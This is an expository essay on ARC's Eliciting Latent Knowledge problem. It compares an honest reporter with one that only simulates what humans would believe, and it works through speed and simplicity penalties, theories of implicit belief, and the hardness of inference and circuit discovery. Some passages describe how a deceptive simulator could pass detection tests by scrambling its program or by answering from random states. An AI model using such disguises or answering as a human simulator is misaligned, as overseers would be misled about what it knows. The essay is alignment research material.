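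Even where Christiano's limit holds, it allows the reporter a lot of computation. If a predictor sums out the diamond early, the reporter may have to repeat nearly all of the inference in a different order, which the limit permits. Suppose a prediction takes 10¹³ steps and a person's whole model of the vault can be run in 10¹⁰. The limit then allows the reporter slightly more than 10¹³ steps, about a thousand times as many as the human model takes. Christiano mentions the possibility that a reporter might need only 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. In this example that would be 10¹⁰ steps, the same as the human model, but with a predictor a thousand times larger the reporter would again need 10¹³.

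ARC's problem statement requires the finished system to run in about the same time as the original predictor. A reporter that doubled the compute needed for each prediction might barely meet that requirement. It would be much less likely to be selected by training that favours reporters using little compute, since a human simulator could match the training answers with a thousandth as much.

### Explicit and implicit belief

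Philosophers and logicians met the same difficulty in models of human belief. Jaakko Hintikka's classic model represents an agent's beliefs by the set of possible worlds that fit them. The agent believes whatever is true in all of those worlds, so it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, a result known as logical omniscience. Hintikka's model therefore cannot represent an agent that has not yet worked out an answer that follows from its beliefs.

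Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher who defends the possible-worlds picture, explains apparent failures of omniscience in other ways. People may not realise which fact a sentence expresses, or they may hold their beliefs in separate states that guide different actions and have never been combined. In the vault example, one part of the network might use the diamond's coordinates while another uses the walls' coordinates. Neither part alone has enough information to determine whether the diamond is inside. On Stalnaker's account, the network as a whole would not yet believe that it is, and the six comparisons would combine the two states.

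*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) distinguishes explicit belief, which is what an agent actually believes, from implicit belief, which includes everything that logically follows from it. For explicit belief, the paper replaces possible worlds with situations in which a sentence may be true, false or both. Let p be "the diamond is at position 3" and q be "the diamond is in the vault", and suppose the predictor explicitly believes both p and "if p then q". It then believes q implicitly, even if it has not derived it. But it need not believe q explicitly, because the conditional amounts to "not p, or q", and a situation in which p is both true and false makes both beliefs true without making q true.

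Explicit belief in this logic still covers more than the sentences an agent has stored. An agent that explicitly believes p also explicitly believes "p or q", even if it has never formed that thought. Levesque wanted a logic that was easier to compute with, and some consequences are easy enough to compute that the logic can include them.

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, extends Levesque's logic to several agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs. It also presents a second logic, in which an agent must, roughly, be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Under this requirement, if the network that learned only τ has no concept of the diamond as something separate from the picture, it has no explicit belief about the diamond, whatever an outsider could infer from its predictions.

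The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a more permissive view. He cited a chess program's designer, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no such sentence appeared in the program. Dennett considered the description useful because it predicted how the program would play. By this standard, a predictor can believe an answer it has not derived if saying so helps people predict its behaviour. Saying so helps very little, though, if the network's outputs depend only on the coordinates and never on whether they fall inside the walls.

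Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees that such descriptions can be useful but argues that the chess program doesn't have the belief. For Cummins, a system believes something only if it represents it while running, can use it as a premise in reasoning and can revise it in light of evidence. Even a program with an explicit instruction to bring the queen out early merely executes the instruction, as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The predictor's coordinates could meet Cummins's conditions, but the underived answer doesn't, because the predictor never represents it. A representation also isn't always a belief. To predict what a guard will do, a predictor may represent the guard's mistaken view that the diamond is safe without using that view as a premise about the room.

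Cummins also describes information that a system carries without representing it. A program that diagnoses faults in a circuit might check the capacitors only after it has confirmed that the power supply works. The fact that it is checking the capacitors then carries the information that the power supply works, even if no variable records this. The lazy predictor that stops tracking the diamond once the sensors are permanently falsified could carry information about tampering in the same way. A reporter that looked only at stored values, and not at which computations the network had skipped, might miss that information.

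In another of Cummins's examples, directions to a house consist only of left and right turns and numbers of houses to count. You can't tell whether two such sets of directions lead to the same house unless you follow them or have a map, because the information is partly in the streets. Similarly, when the network alone does not determine an answer, the network and the real vault together may determine it.

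The cognitive scientist David Kirsh comes closest to Demski's idea. Kirsh measures how explicit information is by the work it takes to extract. The numeral "5" represents the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, because the root has to be calculated. In 1990, Kirsh proposed counting information as explicit if a system can extract it in constant time, meaning time that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Six comparisons for a box-shaped vault would meet this test, so the answer would count as explicit even before the system derived it. An answer that required searching every position in the room would not, because a larger room takes longer to search.

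Kirsh's measure also depends on which system is extracting the answer. Someone who has memorised the powers of five can recall even the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 without calculating it. The same activations could therefore hold an answer explicitly for a large reporter but only implicitly for the network that produced them, if that network has too few layers left to work it out.

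## What an honest reporter costs compared with a human simulator

A penalty can favour the direct translator only if the translator scores lower than the human simulator on whatever is penalised. That can be description length, the information needed to specify a reporter, or running time, the number of steps the reporter takes to answer a question. A program that scans every position in the vault for a diamond is a few lines long but may run for hundreds of millions of steps. Suppose instead that the predictor labels a million materials with arbitrary code numbers. To name the material at one position, a translator needs a dictionary with a million entries but looks up only one of them, so it is long but fast.

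Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on each kind of cost. Each seems to favour honesty at first, and each has a counterexample.

### Description length

Developers already have rough ways to keep networks simple. Early stopping ends training before a network has had time to fit complicated patterns. Weight decay penalises large parameters, so training minimises

error on the questions + λ × (sum of the reporter's squared parameters),

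where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Christiano and colleagues don't commit to one version, because they expect the same counterexample to defeat essentially all of them.

The case for such a penalty comes from listing what each reporter has to contain:

length of simulator = human model + inference procedure + way of finding the observations

length of translator = definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms

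The simulator has to include everything people believe about how thieves, cameras and diamonds affect one another, while the translator only has to identify these things in the predictor. The translator's advantage should be larger if the reporter answers just one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator then needs only a few definitions, but the simulator still needs the whole human model to answer well. Even a reporter this narrow would be useful, because developers could train a general reporter to agree with it.

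The counterexample works because the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator has to specify which bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the translator also has to specify which molecules make up a body, and layers of atoms and fields would add more definitions. Eventually the translator becomes longer than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is not very realistic and could not go on forever, since the physical world has finite complexity, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect.

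The translator gets longer when the predictor's concepts become harder to express in human terms, but not simply because the predictor is larger. If the vault doubles in size, the scanning program only needs a higher limit on its loop. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2022 contest, lists concept mismatch and predictor size as separate difficulties that a winning proposal had to handle. A severe mismatch between concepts makes the translator long, and a very large predictor makes it slow. The list also includes a huge predictor with a shorter description than the human model, as when a few physical laws govern every atom.

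The simulator may also need less extra information than the first comparison suggests. *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, which preceded ARC's report, starts from a system that must represent both the predictor's model of the world and the human one, since people ask questions in human terms. The simulator needs little beyond these two models, because it generates observations from the first and interprets them with the second. An honest reporter also needs a map from one model to the other, so by this argument it is longer than the simulator however small the predictor is.

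If the predictor forecasts footage of people, a related problem is that it probably contains a model of how people think. A reporter that shares the predictor's parameters could reuse that model instead of specifying its own. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because preventing reuse would not stop a reporter from building its own model of people.

The earlier post also considers ways to reverse the order. Specifying the map might save as much complexity as it adds, because the predictor's model and the map together largely determine the human model, so the system wouldn't have to specify that model from scratch. But people may have arrived at their model by looking for simple explanations that predict well. In that case the model is already short to specify, and there is no particular reason to expect the map to give a shorter specification. The post presents this argument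 without much confidence.

Another possibility is to make the observations more complicated. If AI helpers kept designing more ingenious sensors, a simulator would have to describe how all of them work. But it might instead be able to treat the helpers as clever players and work out what such players would do. According to the post, this approach will probably either succeed completely, because attackers cannot fool the sensors at all, or give honesty only a modest, fixed advantage.

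### Running time

The simulator has to do inference across the whole human net even to answer one question, so the penalty on running time works best when it applies to each question separately.

Let N be the number of variables in the predictor, t the number of steps needed to read and process one of them, and P the predictor's own running time. The cost of an honest answer depends on how the predictor holds it:

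- If a few variables give the answer, the reporter reads k of them, which takes kt steps.
- If the answer is spread over a fraction α of the variables, the reporter takes about αNt steps.
- If the reporter has to redo a fraction ρ of the predictor's inference, it takes ρP steps.

The human simulator takes h steps, where h depends on the human model alone. For now, suppose that h is fixed. A lookup then stays cheap however large the predictor grows. The cost of a spread answer grows with N if α stays constant, and the Alignment Research Center assumes that it does, since each node in the human net depends on a constant fraction of the predictor's. Setting αNt equal to h gives the size at which honesty becomes slower than simulation:

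N = h / (αt).

For a redone inference, the crossover comes when the predictor's running time reaches P = h / ρ.

For a predictor with ARC's 10¹³ nodes, suppose for illustration that reading a node takes 10 steps, a prediction takes 10¹⁵ steps, and the human simulator takes 10¹⁰ steps. Suppose also that a spread answer involves 1% of the nodes and an underived one requires the reporter to redo 1% of the inference.

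| Reporter | Formula | Steps per question | Share of the predictor's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of three variables | kt | 30 | practically zero |
| Spread answer | αNt | 10¹² | 0.1% |
| Redone inference | ρP | 10¹³ | 1% |
| Human simulator | h | 10¹⁰ | 0.001% |

With these numbers, an honest reporter becomes slower than the simulator on a spread answer once the predictor has more than 10¹¹ nodes, and this predictor has 10¹³. An honest reporter would still be faster if the answer involved fewer than one node in ten thousand. Scanning the vault's 300 million positions at one-centimetre resolution takes 3 × 10⁹ steps, less than a third of the simulator's time. At one-millimetre resolution there are 300 billion positions, and the scan takes 300 times as long as the simulator.

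The assumption that h is fixed may be wrong. In ARC's setup, the "human" model includes whatever people can learn with the help of AI assistants, and more computation for the predictor would normally mean more for the assistants too. If h grew in proportion to N, the ratio between the computation needed by the two reporters would stay the same and there would be no crossover. ARC assumes that the gap can still become arbitrarily large, because training a network directly may discover things with much less computation than any research process people could follow.

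The result also depends on how time is measured. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a post about training methods that favour fast models, includes a direct estimate of a model's circuit depth among its measures. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. A circuit could check 10¹¹ variables for a diamond simultaneously and then combine the results in pairs, which takes 37 rounds. A spread answer can therefore require many operations in total but little depth. Whether it beats the human simulator on this measure depends on how much of the human inference can also run in parallel.

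An ordinary feedforward network performs the same number of operations on every input, so penalizing its running time doesn't affect what it learns. Christiano and colleagues note that the penalty works only if the reporter's parameters control how long it runs, for instance by letting it stop early.

### Affordable, but not selected

In the example, answering a question honestly adds between 0.1% and 1% to the computation needed for a prediction. This is easily within ARC's limit on the finished system's running time, and an owner who wanted to keep a diamond safe would presumably accept it.

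If both reporters answer every training question correctly, their losses differ only in the penalty, which is a hundred to a thousand times larger for the translator. A smaller λ reduces both penalties, but the translator's is still larger. With no penalty, the loss favours neither reporter. Rewarding slow reporters instead would not help, because pointless steps can make a human simulator slow too.

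A weaker penalty would help if the simulator made mistakes in training. The translator would then have the lower total whenever

extra error of the simulator > λ × (translator's time − simulator's time),

and a small enough λ would satisfy this. So the penalty has to be considered together with the questions used in training, and a speed penalty causes the most trouble when people can ask only questions that the simulator answers perfectly.

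The difference in the resources the two reporters need also weakens other proposals, as the Alignment Research Center found when it judged the contest entries. Some entries rewarded reporters whose answers changed when the predictor's internal state changed, since a human simulator's answers normally depend only on the footage. But a simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible and answer as if it were real, so that its answers vary without being any more truthful.

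Other entries tried to detect a human simulator by testing whether another model could adapt it to predict human behaviour. A simulator can pass this test if its program is scrambled so thoroughly that adapting it is harder than starting again. These tricks require extra computation, but when translation takes much more computation than simulation, a disguised simulator can still need less than the translator. In the example above, a simulator could spend up to 99 times its original running time on a disguise and still be faster than the translator of a spread answer.

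### Cells and objects in the Game of Life

ARC works out both costs more concretely in the Game of Life appendix to its report. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain these totals with a short list of objects and rules. One object, called D, has a size of five and moves diagonally, so if it is at position (4, 10) at step 30, people expect it at (5, 11) at step 34. They call regions they don't understand "active" or "stable", and believe that an active region emits a D on 2% of steps.

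Suppose someone asks whether a certain place contains a D. The translator converts "D" into a pattern of cells and checks whether the pattern is there. The simulator takes the block totals, finds the histories of objects that could have produced them, and adds up the probabilities of those with a D in that place. Both reporters repeat their procedure for each history of the grid that is possible according to the predictor, so the number of grid histories doesn't determine which reporter is faster.

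If the objects people care about consist of m cells each, the translator has to compare every cell with the pattern, which takes time proportional to m. Christiano and colleagues assume that people see larger objects in correspondingly coarser blocks, so the time human inference takes grows more slowly than m. If, for example, the translator takes m steps and the simulator takes 1,000√m, they are equally fast when m is one million. For an object of 100 million cells, the translator takes 100 million steps and the simulator takes 10 million.

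The comparison depends heavily on the assumption about human inference. If the blocks stayed the same size, an object ten times larger would cover about ten times as many blocks. With a fixed amount of work per block, the time needed for human inference would also grow in proportion to m. The ratio between the two reporters' running times would then be constant, and which one was faster would depend on the work per block. If people also had to consider many ways in which the parts of an object might interact, the time needed for human inference could grow faster than m. The human simulator would then be the slower reporter for large enough objects, and a penalty on running time would favour the honest one.

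Two further assumptions favour the simulator. The first is that it can get the block totals with little computation. Adding up a million cells takes about as long as checking them against a pattern, so this holds only if the simulator can use totals that the predictor has already computed for its output. The second is that the translator has to check the whole object. If a small risk of error were acceptable, it could often check a random sample of cells instead, except in objects where a single wrong cell matters, which are common in the Game of Life.

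Christiano and colleagues reason that the translator's description has to include the pattern for each object, which gets longer in proportion to m, while the rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. This holds for irregular patterns, but a pattern made of a thousand copies of one small unit has a short description, because the translator can store the unit once and repeat it. Checking every cell still takes time proportional to m.

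*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which ARC's report superseded, uses more realistic proportions. People watch an area of 10¹⁰ by 10¹⁰ cells, divided into blocks of 10⁷ by 10⁷. Their picture therefore has 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, about the resolution of a camera, and they get a new one every 10⁸ steps. They divide the world into gliders, "still life" that never changes and "soup" that changes in a disorderly way.

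In the example, people build thick walls of still life to keep something safe. An adversary turns part of a wall into soup designed to keep its number of live cells constant. Every block total stays the same, so a human simulator answers that the wall is still life. A direct translator can answer correctly by comparing the cells at successive steps. If the wall has changed, the translator may find a difference early. But to confirm that a block is unchanged, it has to check all 10¹⁴ cells, a hundred million times as many as there are numbers in the whole picture. If most walls in training are intact, the translator has to do this full check nearly every time.

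Small objects are much easier to find. In a 2022 post on gliders, the Alignment Research Center asks how a detector could recognise the five-cell pattern without anyone describing it in advance. The post starts from the surprisingly frequent coincidences between the two sensors. An estimate that treats the cells as independent predicts far too few of them. The first improvement is to include the gliders that appear by chance in about 0.004% of starting positions and usually have a clear path, which brings the estimate much closer to the observed rate of 0.01%.

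The explanation also identifies the five cells and their path as the things the detector should check in each new case. Checking them takes few steps compared with simulating the whole grid. Finding the explanation is most of the work, but it happens once and doesn't count towards the detector's description length or running time.

The post considers a complexity penalty here too, but applies it to the explanation instead of the reporter. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the connection between the sensors, and the rest comes from "acorns", small patterns that grow as they evolve and occasionally set off both sensors. If an explanation has to cover only 99.9% of the connection, the simplest one can leave out acorns, and a detector based on it will not mistake them for gliders. ARC thinks this works better than other ways of regularizing a reporter, but doesn't think it always works. It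 has moved on to a different use of such explanations.

### Reusing the predictor's inference

The strongest reply to the running-time counterexample is that h may not be fixed, even if the human model is. ARC's more capable human simulator does the best inference it can, and some questions require much more inference than others. The direct translator can skip some of this work because the predictor has already done its own inference, and the penalty applies only to what the reporter does afterwards.

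Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the operator who tampers with the vault by hand and supplies the labels. The camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator builds a plan around number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A human simulator has to check all 100 to match the operator's labels. If the predictor foresees that the footage will look normal, it must have identified what the plan does to the camera, and the translator can start from that result.

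Suppose each check takes 10⁸ steps, so that checking all 100 weaknesses takes the 10¹⁰ steps assumed earlier. If the operator combines two weaknesses, checking all 4,950 possible pairs takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps, which is still fewer than translating a spread answer takes in the earlier example. If the operator combines three, checking all 161,700 possible combinations takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ steps. The simulator is then slower than both the translator of a spread answer and the reporter that redoes 1% of the inference, unless it has a shortcut for ruling out combinations.

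This advantage could last as predictors grow, as long as the training questions also get harder. The translator can save up to all the computation that human inference would have needed, which has no fixed limit. The saving in description length is limited, because reuse can shorten the translator by at most the length of the human model. A sufficiently strange predictor could add more than that to the length of the translation.

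ARC answers that the training questions may be too easy for reuse to matter. If a modest amount of inference in the human model is enough to answer all of them, h stays constant, and a large enough predictor again makes the honest translator slower than the simulator. The training data would therefore have to contain hard problems that the predictor has already solved in order to forecast the footage. People would also have to know the answers, perhaps because they planned the events themselves. Asking what an encrypted message says, for example, would not help. Decrypting it might take the simulator too much computation, but the predictor would not have decrypted it either, so the translator would have nothing to reuse.

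Even then, an honest reporter has to be faster than a simulator sped up in other ways. For example, a reporter could read from the predictor which of the 100 weaknesses a plan exploits and then do all its other inference in the human model. It would answer these training questions quickly and correctly but could miss an attack that uses physics unknown to people. To rule out such reporters, the training data would need hard questions about many different things.

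*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* summarises the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's arguments for and against penalising running time. One problem with a strong penalty is that memorising the answers in a table may be the fastest way to answer a fixed set of training questions. A penalty on description length discourages this, but it also counts against the translator if the translator is longer than the simulator, so the balance between the two penalties is crucial. Under a penalty of K + log T, the combination Demski used to measure knowledge, a reporter that runs a thousand times faster gains only about 10 bits, so a translator with that advantage would still lose if its description were 11 bits longer.

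Pressure for speed can also make an honest reporter unreliable. If the diamond in the training data is always either on its pedestal or outside the vault, the reporter can save time by checking only the pedestal. It would then wrongly report the diamond missing if someone moved it elsewhere in the vault.

Christiano and colleagues still consider running time more promising than their earlier proposals. The Alignment Research Center assumes in its contest rules that a person questioning the reporter cannot think of questions that require hard inference, but it leaves open that the designer of a training method might find a way to generate them. Christiano and colleagues would be happy even if the fastest reporter were not fully honest and only used direct translation internally to save time, because developers could then try to separate the translator from the rest of the reporter.

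## How hard inference in a world model can be

So far we have assumed a figure for the computation needed to redo the predictor's inference, such as 1% of the predictor's running time. The actual amount depends on how the variables connect, what the predictor has observed and which question the owner asks. It can range from a few multiplications to more steps than any computer could perform.

### Sampling forwards and reasoning backwards

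Suppose a vault has 100 switches and several hundred sensors. Each sensor depends on three of the switches and trips for exactly one of their eight possible settings. To simulate a thief who sets the switches at random, a program draws 100 random bits and then checks each sensor, which takes a few hundred steps.

Now suppose the program has to work backwards from the observation that every sensor stayed silent. The simplest method is to run the simulation repeatedly and keep only the runs that match it. If the observation has probability p, getting one match takes 1/p runs on average. If only one setting in 2¹⁰⁰ keeps every sensor silent, that is about 10³⁰ runs.

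Cleverer methods exist, but a general shortcut is unlikely because finding a silent setting is a version of 3-SAT, a famously hard logic puzzle. Each condition in 3-SAT involves three true-or-false variables and rules out one combination of their values, and the task is to find values that meet every condition. *Investigate the complexity of exact inference*, a student exercise, suggests how to turn any such puzzle into a Bayes net with one variable for each switch, one for each sensor and one for whether all the sensors are silent.

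Take three switches and three sensors. One sensor trips when all the switches are off, another when only the first two are on, and another when only the last two are on. This rules out three of the eight settings, so a random setting keeps all the sensors silent with probability 5/8. For n switches,

P(all silent) = (number of silent settings) / 2ⁿ.

Computing this probability exactly therefore means counting the puzzle's solutions, and just knowing whether the probability is above zero tells you whether a solution exists.

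Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayes nets is NP-hard. If an algorithm could do it efficiently for every net, we could also use that algorithm to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. An efficient algorithm here is one that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do exact inference in every net, though nobody has proved it. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains Cooper's result and the stronger ones that followed.

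Estimating a probability is also hard. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard to approximate a conditional probability p, whether the estimate has to fall between p − ε and p + ε or between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, the first result holds for any ε below 0.5. Always answering 0.5, whatever the net, is never off by more than 0.5, and no efficient algorithm is likely to guarantee a smaller error on every net. Randomized algorithms that are allowed to fail occasionally would not help either, unless another widely held conjecture is false.

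Even rough estimates are hard, as a change to the vault shows. Suppose the door has opened, and two situations were equally likely beforehand. In one, a thief set the 100 switches at random, and the door opened because every sensor stayed silent. In the other, nobody was there, and the door opened through a fault with probability 2⁻¹¹⁰. If at least one silent setting exists, the thief is at least 1,024 times as likely as the fault to have opened the door, so the probability that there was a thief is above 99.9%. If no silent setting exists, that probability is zero. An estimate that is off by as much as 0.4 would still distinguish these cases and so solve the puzzle.

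Rough estimates are easy when there is no observation to explain. With about 10,000 forward runs, you can usually estimate to within one percentage point the probability that a particular sensor trips, no matter how many variables the net has.

Roth showed in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993; journal version 1996) that counting the solutions to a problem can be hard even when finding one is trivial. For example, each rule in a list might require at least one of two named guards to be on duty. Putting every guard on duty satisfies all the rules, but no efficient method is known for counting the rosters that do. Roth also showed that approximating the count is intractable in most of the restricted cases studied. A predictor might therefore easily find one explanation for what it observes but have no good estimate of that explanation's probability, which depends on how many other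 explanations there are.

Dagum and Luby also found a large class of easier cases. Each value of each variable has a ratio between its highest and lowest probability across the settings of the variable's parents. If the largest of these ratios is not too big, a randomised algorithm can approximate conditional probabilities efficiently. In the earlier chain with a barrier, a diamond and a camera, the largest ratio is 10, because the camera fails to show a diamond with probability 0.5 when the diamond has gone and 0.05 when it is there. In the switch example, the ratio is unbounded, because each sensor trips with certainty for one setting and never for the others.

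Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from nearly deterministic variables. Inference may therefore be easier in a vault full of noisy equipment, although many noisy readings of the same thing can together determine it almost as firmly as one exact reading. The difficulty also depends on the question. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi showed in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding the single most probable explanation remains NP-hard even when all the probabilities are well away from zero. An owner who asks how likely a theft is may therefore get an answer far sooner than one who asks for the most likely full account of what happened.

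### Treewidth

The computation needed for exact inference depends mainly on how densely the variables connect, which treewidth measures. To find the treewidth, we first draw a line between any two variables that share a child and ignore the direction of the arrows. We then sort the variables into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree, so that every connected pair appears together in some group and the groups containing any given variable form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth, w, is the size of the largest group minus one, in the arrangement that makes this number smallest.

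A simple chain has a treewidth of 1, because groups of two neighbours are enough. The standard algorithm makes a table for each group, with an entry for every combination of values. If each variable has k possible values, the largest table has k^(w+1) entries, so the total work for n variables is at most on the order of

n · k^(w+1).

For a chain of 1,000 two-valued variables, the calculation takes 1,000 × 2², or 4,000, steps. If the net has the same number of variables but a treewidth of 40, a single table can have 2⁴¹ entries, about 2.2 trillion, and the calculation could take about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. Listing every state of that net would take far longer, because it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹.

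Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this for arbitrary nets. Their proof assumes that solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, a stronger assumption than the one behind Cooper's result. The result still allows for algorithms that exploit some other feature of a particular net.

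The vault's predictor would need to exploit such features. Suppose it has a variable for each of the 300 million positions in the room, and each variable depends on its neighbours. To divide the room into two parts that do not touch, you must remove a slice of at least 1,000 by 300 positions, so the treewidth is on the order of 300,000. Exact inference would then require tables with something like 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries. Christiano and colleagues let readers imagine a predictor that lists every possible world, but note that approximate inference would be more realistic.

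### When a second question costs little

If the predictor has already done some inference, a reporter may be able to reuse it. This works best when the graph is a tree, with only one path between any two variables. The predictor can then do inference by passing messages along the edges. Each message summarises what the variables on one side of an edge imply about the variable on the other side.

Suppose the camera in the earlier chain shows a diamond. The message from the camera to the diamond variable consists of two numbers, 0.95 and 0.5, the probabilities of this picture with and without the diamond. The next message, from the diamond to the barrier, consists of the two values of τ from before, 0.905 and 0.59. The barrier had a 0.3 chance of dropping in time, so the probability that it did is now

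0.3 × 0.905 / 0.6845 ≈ 40%.

A reporter can find the probability that the diamond is there by reusing the camera's message and computing only one new message, from the barrier to the diamond. The new message gives the probabilities before the picture came in, which are 0.41 and 0.59. Combining the two messages gives the same 57% as before, even though the original forecast had summed out the diamond variable.

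A tree with n variables has n − 1 edges. One message along each edge is enough to find the probabilities for one variable. One message in each direction along each edge, 2(n − 1) in total, is enough to find them for every variable. With 1,000 variables, that means 999 messages for one variable and 1,998 for all of them. Repeating the one-variable calculation separately for each variable would take 999,000 messages.

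The same method works on graphs that are not trees if the messages pass between groups of variables, but larger groups need larger messages. At a treewidth of 40, one message can contain 2⁴⁰ numbers, about a trillion. A predictor that avoids this work by approximating may store nothing that helps answer a different question.

In the switch example, suppose the predictor observes that every sensor is silent and nobody is touching the switches. It doesn't need to work out how the switches are set to forecast that the sensors will stay silent, so the forecast might take a single step. If the owner asks whether switch 17 is on, the reporter has to solve the whole puzzle without help from the forecast, and that might take longer than anyone can wait.

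### An encrypted message

Encryption is an even clearer case. Christiano and colleagues mention it to show that exact inference is not always feasible, since a predictor that sees only an encrypted message has practically no chance of recovering the original text. They add that a person could write and encrypt a text that an observer identical to that person would need exponential time to recover.

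Suppose the cipher is sound and uses a 128-bit key. Encrypting a message takes a tiny fraction of a second, but trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys would take about ten trillion years, even for a computer that tried 10¹⁸ of them every second.

Whether a reporter can recover an encrypted message, and how easily, depends on what the predictor has besides the encrypted text. If the predictor simulated someone choosing a message and a key and then encrypting the message, the message is already one of its variables and the reporter can copy it. If the predictor has the key but has not used it, the reporter can decrypt the message with little computation. If the predictor has only the encrypted text, neither it nor the reporter can recover the message, because that requires the key.

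In this last case, the answer may still be determined but not yet derived. If an English message is more than a few dozen letters long, probably only one key turns the encrypted text into sensible English, so the text determines the answer even though nobody can find it. But if the key is random, as long as the message and never reused, every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so more computation wouldn't help.

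The example shows that no practical reporter can answer every question whose answer follows from what the predictor holds. This counts against Demski's level 3, which would require such answers. Honest reporting may still be possible, because an honest reporter can answer that the predictor has not worked out the message.

It also does not show that honesty takes more computation than simulating a human. When the predictor has simulated the encryption, the direct translator can read off the message, while a human simulator that sees only the predicted footage would have to break the cipher. This is an extreme form of the reuse argument against ARC's running-time counterexample. Such cases are difficult to turn into training data, though, because people could not supply a true label for a message that exists only in a simulation.

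### What one pass through a network can do

A neural network rarely has to do inference from scratch, because it can learn shortcuts during training. If thieves in the training data use only ten settings of the switches, the network can learn to recognise the signs of each and never search the other combinations. Any hard inference then happens during training, if it happens at all. The shortcut can be fast and accurate on familiar cases but wrong when a thief finds an eleventh setting. A direct translator would pass on that mistake, since it can report only what the predictor has worked out.

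Without a shortcut, the network has to do the work in a limited number of steps. A language model that uses all of its trillion parameters performs roughly two trillion multiplications and additions for each word or word fragment it processes. That is enough to read a large table but far too few to try 2¹⁰⁰ settings.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more specific limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, then circuits of a fixed depth, made of simple gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on, can compute anything it computes in one pass. These circuits can be very wide, so they can do a great deal in parallel, but most computer scientists believe they cannot follow arbitrarily long chains of steps where each step depends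 on the one before.

For example, suppose a diamond is under one of five cups and the footage shows someone swapping the cups. If that belief is right, no single transformer of this kind can track the diamond in one pass for every sequence of swaps, however long. We can conclude little from this about any particular length. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,000 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. A network with dozens of layers may have enough layers to do this.

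Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers can solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm. They still cannot solve NP-hard problems in general, unless those problems also have polynomial-time algorithms.

These limits also bound the computation the reporter needs to recover an answer the predictor worked out, since at worst it can rerun the part of the pass that did so. The reporter therefore faces exponential computation only for answers the predictor did not work out, and in the worst of these cases the predictor could not have done so either.

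### Finding the right parts of a network

A reporter may be fast to run but hard to find. Researchers who study the insides of networks often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons and connections that accounts for some behaviour. Checking a proposed circuit on one input is easy, because you can switch everything else off and see whether the output stays the same. Finding the smallest circuit that passes is much harder, because a network with 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of neurons.

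In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied many versions of this problem for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks made of successive layers of neurons. They proved that many are intractable. Several remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough, or when quantities such as circuit size are small.

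They also found that some less ambitious versions are tractable. In one, the goal is only to find a working circuit with at least one neuron it cannot do without. You can do this by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. This takes at most 1,000 tests for 1,000 neurons, but the circuit may still include many neurons that contribute nothing.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites Adolfi and colleagues' results and develops automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method whose computation grows with the number of pairs of locations it considers in the network, so doubling the number of locations roughly quadruples the computation. Its speed is consistent with the hardness results because a fast method need not guarantee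 finding the smallest circuit.

To turn a circuit that explains the predicted footage into a reporter, someone still has to work out which part of it represents the diamond. Christiano and colleagues think this is straightforward if a single neuron represents it, since people could look through the neurons by hand. They worry most about cases where identifying a human concept in the network takes a more complex description than the predictor itself. A reporter could then easily create the structure that researchers are looking for, so they would need some way to tell whether it was already in the predictor.

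### Hard cases and ordinary ones

These hardness results all concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method is likely to work in every case, but not that typical cases are hard. *Probabilistic Inference* notes that real problems often have structure that an algorithm can exploit, such as variables that have no direct influence on each other. *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) describes how the early hardness result led researchers to study approximations, rules of thumb and average cases.

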